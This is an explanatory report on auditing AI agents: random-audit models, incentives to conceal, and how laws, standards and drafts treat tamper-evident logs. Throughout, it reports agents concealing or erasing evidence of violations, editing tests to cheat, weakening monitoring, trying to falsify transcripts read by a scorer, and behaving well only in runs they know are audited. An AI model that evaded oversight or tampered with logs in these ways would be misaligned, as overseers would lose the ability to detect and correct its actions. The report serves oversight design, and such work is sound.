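Re-running a step tests what a model would output, but it does not show what an agent did. If a log records that an agent emailed a customer an invoice for $400, the auditor can re-run the step that wrote the email and get a similar text, which makes it plausible that the model wrote the original. This does not show that the agent sent the email, or that it sent no other emails. The auditor also cannot re-run the sending step without emailing the customer again.

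Alimoğlu's method saves a website's reply and feeds it to the re-run. This tests whether the agent's answer fits the reply, but not whether the website sent it, so a harness that invented the reply would pass. The check also can't detect omitted steps, because an auditor can only re-run steps that are in the log.

### Gans and Holden's model of random audits

Re-running every step five times would multiply the work, so an auditor would probably check only a sample. If the agent can't predict which runs will be sampled, the checks may also deter it from breaking the rules in the other runs.

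The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analyze random audits in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider in their model sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent either stays within its authorization or takes an unauthorized action, which it can put effort into hiding. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but lead the remaining violators to hide theirs more thoroughly.

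A simplified version, with notation and numbers that are not Gans and Holden's, shows why both effects occur. Let staying within the rules be worth zero to the agent, and let a violation be worth

*b* − *a* × *s* × *P* − *c*

Here *b* is the gain from the violation, *a* is the probability of an audit, *s* is the probability that the evidence survives, *P* is the penalty and *c* is the cost of concealment. Spending more on concealment lowers *s*. The agent commits the violation if the total is above zero.

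Raising the audit rate *a* increases the expected penalty at every level of concealment, so violations with a small gain stop being worthwhile. It also increases the benefit of concealment. If hiding an action lowers *s* by 0.6, the agent's expected penalty falls by 0.6 × *a* × *P*, which grows with *a*.

For example, suppose the penalty is 100 and evidence survives 90% of the time if the agent does nothing to hide it. The agent can reduce this to 30% at a cost of 9.

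| Audit rate | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a concealed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 | 9 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 | 9 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 |

If 100 agents have possible gains spread evenly between 0 and 30, the 70 with gains above 9 break the rules openly at an audit rate of 10%. At 30%, only the 40 with gains above 18 break the rules, and they all conceal it. Tripling the audit rate prevents 30 violations, but the chance of catching each remaining one is still 9%.

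The improvement would look larger in the auditor's own statistics than it really is. On average, 10 audits at the lower rate find 6.3 violations, while 30 audits at the higher rate find 3.6. The share of audits that find a violation falls from 63% to 12%, a drop of about four-fifths, but the true number of violations falls by less than half.

### When rare audits are enough

According to Market Business News, Gans and Holden find that infrequent audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent does not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can set strong enough penalties.

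In the example, if evidence always has at least a 30% chance of surviving concealment, auditing 1% of runs is enough with a penalty of 10,000. The expected penalty is then at least 0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 30, which is as much as any agent could gain. But if an agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 12, it never has to lose more than 12 by breaking the rules. The 60 agents with gains above 12 will therefore break them however large the penalty is. For an agent that can overwrite its log with one shell command, the cost of erasing the evidence is close to zero.

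Secrecy matters because an agent that knew which 20% of runs the auditor would check could behave well in those and break the rules in the other 80%. The auditor would find no violations. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that auditing more often does not make an estimated violation rate valid if the agent can tell when it is being audited.

### Better records or more audits

If an auditor checks 20% of runs and evidence survives half the time, the audits catch 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of violations. Doubling the audit rate would raise this to 20%, and so would making the evidence survive every time. For a company with 1,000 runs a day, doubling the audit rate means 200 extra audits every day, while moving the log to a separate machine is mostly a one-time expense.

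More audits also cannot compensate for very poor records. If evidence survived only 5% of the time, auditing every run would catch 5% of violations, while auditing 20% of runs with reliable records would catch 20%. But if evidence survived half the time, auditing 60% of runs would catch 30% of violations, more than the 20% caught with reliable records and fewer audits.

These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way whatever the auditor does. If it responds to the auditor, better records become more valuable because they make concealment pointless. Among the 100 agents in the earlier example, at an audit rate of 30%, concealment reduces the expected cost of a violation from 27 to 18. If the agents couldn't alter the log and evidence survived 90% of the time even when they tried to conceal it, the cost would stay at 27 and 10 agents would break the rules instead of 40. To get the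 same result with the old log, the company would have to audit 60% of runs.

Audits may also flag more suspicious cases than people can review. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds, in a model of firms and regulators, that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence.

Waiting for more evidence before imposing a penalty has a cost too. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) includes an example in which each audit signal exposes a violation with probability 0.4, and the overseer reviews the signals in blocks of *n*. The prospect of losing access deters the agent if its gain is at most

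*δ*<sup>n</sup> × (1 − 0.6<sup>n</sup>) × *L*

where *L* is what the agent loses when the overseer restricts it, and *δ* is how much weight it gives to a loss one period later. With *δ* = 0.9, reviewing after one signal deters gains of up to 0.36 *L*. Waiting for three signals raises this to 0.57 *L*, but waiting for ten lowers it to 0.35 *L*, because the penalty comes so late.

### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

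These models assume that the agent weighs a possible penalty against its gain. An employee may behave well to keep a job, but it is unclear what an AI agent has to lose. The LessWrong post *alignment as equilibrium design* starts from the economist Gary Becker's model of a "rational offender" and treats fine-tuning (further training of an AI that misbehaved) as the penalty.

A penalty of this kind could work even if the agent never thinks about it, because training makes penalized behavior less common. But the developer can penalize only the violations it catches. If undetected violations still earn a reward, training may teach the agent to conceal them, as Gans and Holden's model would predict. An insurer usually cannot retrain the agent, but it can raise the company's premium. Companies respond to costs, so Gans and Holden's model may describe the audited company better than it describes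 the agent.

Experiments on threats and oversight have given mixed results. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents could cheat on coding tasks, such as by editing the test file. In the registered experiment, a threat of review deterred only one of the models, while a stated rule worked for all of them. A third of the cheating agents considered whether they would be caught. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight on AI agents that set prices. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, but GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three.

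Behavior outside experiments is no easier to explain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for this.

The prediction about concealment has better support. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts looked for ways to falsify them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models that incident, finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with any evidence they can reach. The model's results support raising the perceived risk of detection, for example with honeytokens, fake data that alerts defenders when an intruder uses it.

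Many of the tasks in that incident were probably impossible, a case Gans and Holden also analyze. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 for stopping, and the only penalty for cheating is losing that 1. With a 10% chance of being caught, cheating on an impossible task is worth 0.9 on average. Even with a 90% chance, it is worth 0.1, still more than stopping.

Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for recognizing that a task cannot be completed safely. If stopping earned 0.5 and getting caught subtracted an extra 5, cheating with a 10% chance of being caught would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so stopping would be better. The provider would have to set the credit carefully, because an agent that earns too much for stopping may give up on difficult tasks it could have solved.

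## What laws and standards require of AI logs

Random audits deter violations only if the evidence survives, and a company with something to hide may prefer that it doesn't. Most of the relevant laws and standards require logging, but fewer require that the logs be protected against later changes. Only one text clearly requires an outsider to hold the records, and it is a draft with no official standing.

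### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) need to monitor it. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to each match, and the people who verified the result.

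Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Harm from a bad loan decision may become apparent after more than six months, so an insurer may want its contract to require a longer period.

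None of these articles mentions hash chains, signatures or outside copies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not architectures. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might read this as covering logs, but a provider that edits its own log is not a third party. The Act deters such edits mainly through a fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, which works only if someone can show that the information was wrong.

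Many agents also fall outside these duties. Surapani and colleagues note that even in a listed field such as employment, the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. A coding agent that repairs a program and saves "tests passed" in a results file would normally not be high-risk, so Article 12 would not require any log of its work.

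The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, as The National Law Review reported that month. The law moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Some technical documents still give the old date, including *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format revised on August 19. *Agent Audit Trail* also attributes the six-month minimum and a duty to follow recognized standards to Article 12, but the adopted article contains neither.

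The Act does not require tamper-evident logs, but a technical standard could. ISO/IEC 24970 is about AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that covers logging. Sharif claims that hash chaining meets the "record integrity requirements" of the European draft but quotes no such requirement. Sharif describes the ISO/IEC standard as one on life-cycle processes and mentions traceability but not tamper-evidence. These descriptions are weak evidence that either standard requires tamper-evident logs. Even if the European standard did, companies could comply with the Act in another way, because following a harmonized standard is voluntary and only gives them a legal presumption that they comply.

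### Controls for US federal systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for federal information systems. It sorts systems into low, moderate and high levels by how much harm a failure could do, and higher levels require more controls.

Control AU-9 applies at all three levels. According to STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, it requires organizations to protect logs and logging tools from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion", and to alert someone when they detect any of these. This goes further than the AI Act, but it covers only unauthorized actions. An administrator whose job includes managing the logs is authorized to change them, and an agent run under that administrator's account has the same access.

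The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH AU-9(3)* shows that cryptographic protection of logs is mandatory only at the high level. If the organization holds the keys, it could still alter its own logs and reapply the protection.

AU-10, the control on non-repudiation, also applies only at the high level, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025). The control requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions. The reference to processes fits AI agents well. For cloud services that federal agencies use, FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* requires these actions to include at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data.

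Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can show that the holder of a key authorized a task, but not that a person intended each action that followed. If a manager approves "pay the overdue invoices" and the agent pays one of them twice, the signed approval is genuine, but the manager never meant to approve the second payment. In a 2026 survey they cite, only 28% of organizations could trace an action back to a person in all their environments.

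AC-5, on separation of duties, comes closest to keeping a log out of the hands of the people whose actions it records. It requires organizations to identify duties that different people should perform. Under NIST's guidance, for example, staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. An employee who wanted to misuse access and hide it would then need a colleague's help. But both people work for the same organization, so the control gives little assurance to an insurer who suspects the organization itself. The control also refers to the duties of individuals, so an AI agent with credentials for both roles could combine them unless the organization applied the rule to agents too.

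The catalog also leaves completeness largely to the organization. Under AU-12, systems generate records for the event types the organization has selected, so a log can omit events the organization chose not to record and still comply fully.

### A question from NIST

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked the public how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". This was one question in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which imposes no duties. Surapani and colleagues overstate it when they describe the NCCoE as calling for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

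The question also assumes that agents write their own logs, so even a protected log could misstate an agent's intent. The standards that Booth and colleagues list for the project mostly concern identity and access, and the project is planned to produce a practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the center has since published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

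### The auditability principle from Singapore

In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under one of these principles, auditability, authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterward.

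Under the guidance, developers build logs that capture tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Deployers configure the logs for their own use and make them tamper-evident. The principle does not require anyone else to write or hold the logs, even though an outside auditor might be auditing either group.

The official texts quoted in the companion report support only part of its claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. A Chinese safety framework calls for operators of large models to maintain operational logs, China's computer emergency response team wants a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw agents, and the AI Act requires automatic recording. None of the quoted passages mentions tampering. The report's examples of tamper-evidence come from industry and include an IBM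 framework and an Alibaba Cloud logging service.

### Two internet drafts compared

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, the internet's standards body. Neither is an adopted standard, so a company that follows one cannot claim to meet an IETF requirement. Anyone can submit an internet draft, which is valid for at most six months and carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The IETF's page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists no stream, meaning that no group had taken it up for publication. The April version of Emirdag's draft expires on October 15, 2026.

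SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is an architecture in which one party signs statements and a separate service registers them. Suppose a company's agent transfers £500 for a customer. The two drafts would handle the record differently:

| Step | Agent Audit Trail | SCITT profile |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | For a high-risk system, the recorder logs the authorization | No separate record required |
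| After the transfer | The recorder logs the outcome and links it to the previous record by hash | The company signs a record and sends it to an independent custodian |
| Storage | The company may keep the only copy | The custodian checks the hash links and numbering, keeps the record and returns a signed receipt |

Under the Agent Audit Trail, the company can change the record a day later and recompute the hash chain to match. Signatures are optional and are made with the agent's key, which the company may well control. Sharif recommends depositing a hash of each session in a separate append-only system but does not require it. Under the SCITT profile, the company cannot change the record without the custodian's help. If the company never records a second transfer, neither format reveals the omission, though the customer's bank statement would.

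Sharif's rule about logging the authorization first makes sense, because a log written afterward cannot show that any check took place before the money moved. But the recorder itself enters the time at which it wrote each entry. Sharif calls a false time a violation, and an auditor would need an outside timestamp to detect one.

The Agent Audit Trail allows agents without an externally verified identity to record their own actions, but recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, for other agents. Sharif argues that this recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true if the company is worried about its agent, but a company that owns the gateway can program it to omit or alter them.

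Emirdag requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior, and acknowledges that the guarantees are void if the company running the agent is also the custodian. That company still captures and signs the records. It must submit each one within 300 seconds of capture, but this deadline doesn't reliably limit the time for rewriting, because the company also supplies the capture time. It could hold a record for an hour and enter a later time. Only an outside trace of the action, such as a bank's timestamp, would expose the delay.

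The profile covers only "material" actions, such as transferring money, forming contracts or accessing regulated data. Running tests in a folder would probably not count. Emirdag also claims that a gap in the numbering reveals suppressed records even if an attacker controls the capture software, but an action that was never numbered leaves no gap.

### AIUC-1 and the missing witness

Vendors may adopt tamper-evident logging for commercial reasons before the law requires it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. Kuan says AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask about it. He expects vendors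 to adopt such logs because they help close sales. So far, most of the package's users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

A vendor can change records and then recompute its own hash chain, so Halo-record needs an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor runs the witness itself, its customers have no proof that the records are unchanged.

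Who should serve as the witness is an open question. Kuan plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. If vendors pay for the witness, it will depend on the companies whose logs it checks. Customers and insurers have better incentives, and storing two numbers costs almost nothing. But a witness for only one customer cannot show that others received the same log. A regulator or a shared network of witnesses could, though none of these texts requires either to serve as the witness.

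The following table compares what the texts ask for. The entries for AIUC-1 rest on Kuan's description.

| Text and status | Recording | Protection against change | Completeness | Outside writer or keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, a law for high-risk systems | Required | Not specified | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Not required |
| SP 800-53, controls for US federal systems | Required | Against unauthorized changes | Event types that the organization selects | Not required |
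| NCCoE concept paper, questions for comment | Asks how | Asks how | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Singapore principle, voluntary | Expected | Expected | Enough to reconstruct decisions and actions | Not mentioned |
| Agent Audit Trail, an individual draft | Required | Hash chain | No gaps in the chain | Separate recorder recommended for some agents |
| SCITT profile, an individual draft | Required for material actions | Hash chain, signatures and receipts | One record per material action | Outside keeper, but the company writes |
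| AIUC-1, a private standard | Required | Required | Unclear | Unclear |

A company's duty to record everything does not let an auditor check that it did. Zhao proves that the auditor cannot check this from the company's own log.

Legislators and regulators can at least demand that records be protected against changes, as they do in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which Emirdag lists among the relevant regulations, long required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, the rule has also allowed systems that keep a time-stamped trail of every change.

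### Personal data, secrets and deletion

There are good reasons not to record everything permanently. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the user's whole task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access tokens. Someone who stole the log might learn more than they could from any single system the agent used.

Halo-record and the Agent Audit Trail therefore store hashes of raw inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Halo-record adds a summary, redacted with patterns that match common formats for secrets and personal data. These patterns would probably catch a credit card number but could miss a customer's description of an illness. Storing only hashes makes the log less useful, because an auditor can read a result such as "3 tests failed" only if the company has kept the original text elsewhere and produces it.

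Hashes can also reveal short pieces of data. Emirdag's format keeps a hash of each value that the company removes before signing. A ten-digit account number has only 10<sup>10</sup> possible values, so a computer that tries a million per second can test them all in under three hours. Mixing a long random value into each hash would prevent this, but the draft does not require it.

Data protection law may also require companies to delete logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives people the right to have it erased in some cases. An exception covers data that a company must keep by law, so a hiring system's logs would probably be exempt from erasure requests for as long as the AI Act requires the company to keep them. That exception would not cover a coding agent's logs, although others might.

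The Agent Audit Trail replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its time and position, gives a reason for the deletion and stores the old hash, so the next record's link to it still matches. A company could misuse this by deleting an embarrassing record and citing privacy. The auditor would see when the company made the original record and what type of action it described, but not its contents. The auditor could reasonably ask for the erasure request as a check.

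Emirdag's SCITT profile leaves erasure to the custodian but also forbids the custodian to delete or modify any record it has accepted. The hash links depend only on a hash of each record's content, so the custodian could in principle discard the content and keep the links, but the profile's rules don't allow this.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event with its own key, so a company could also make an event unreadable by destroying its key, without breaking the chain. This would satisfy a duty to erase data only if the data protection authority accepted that data nobody can decrypt counts as erased. An auditor would have to examine the event before the company destroyed the key.
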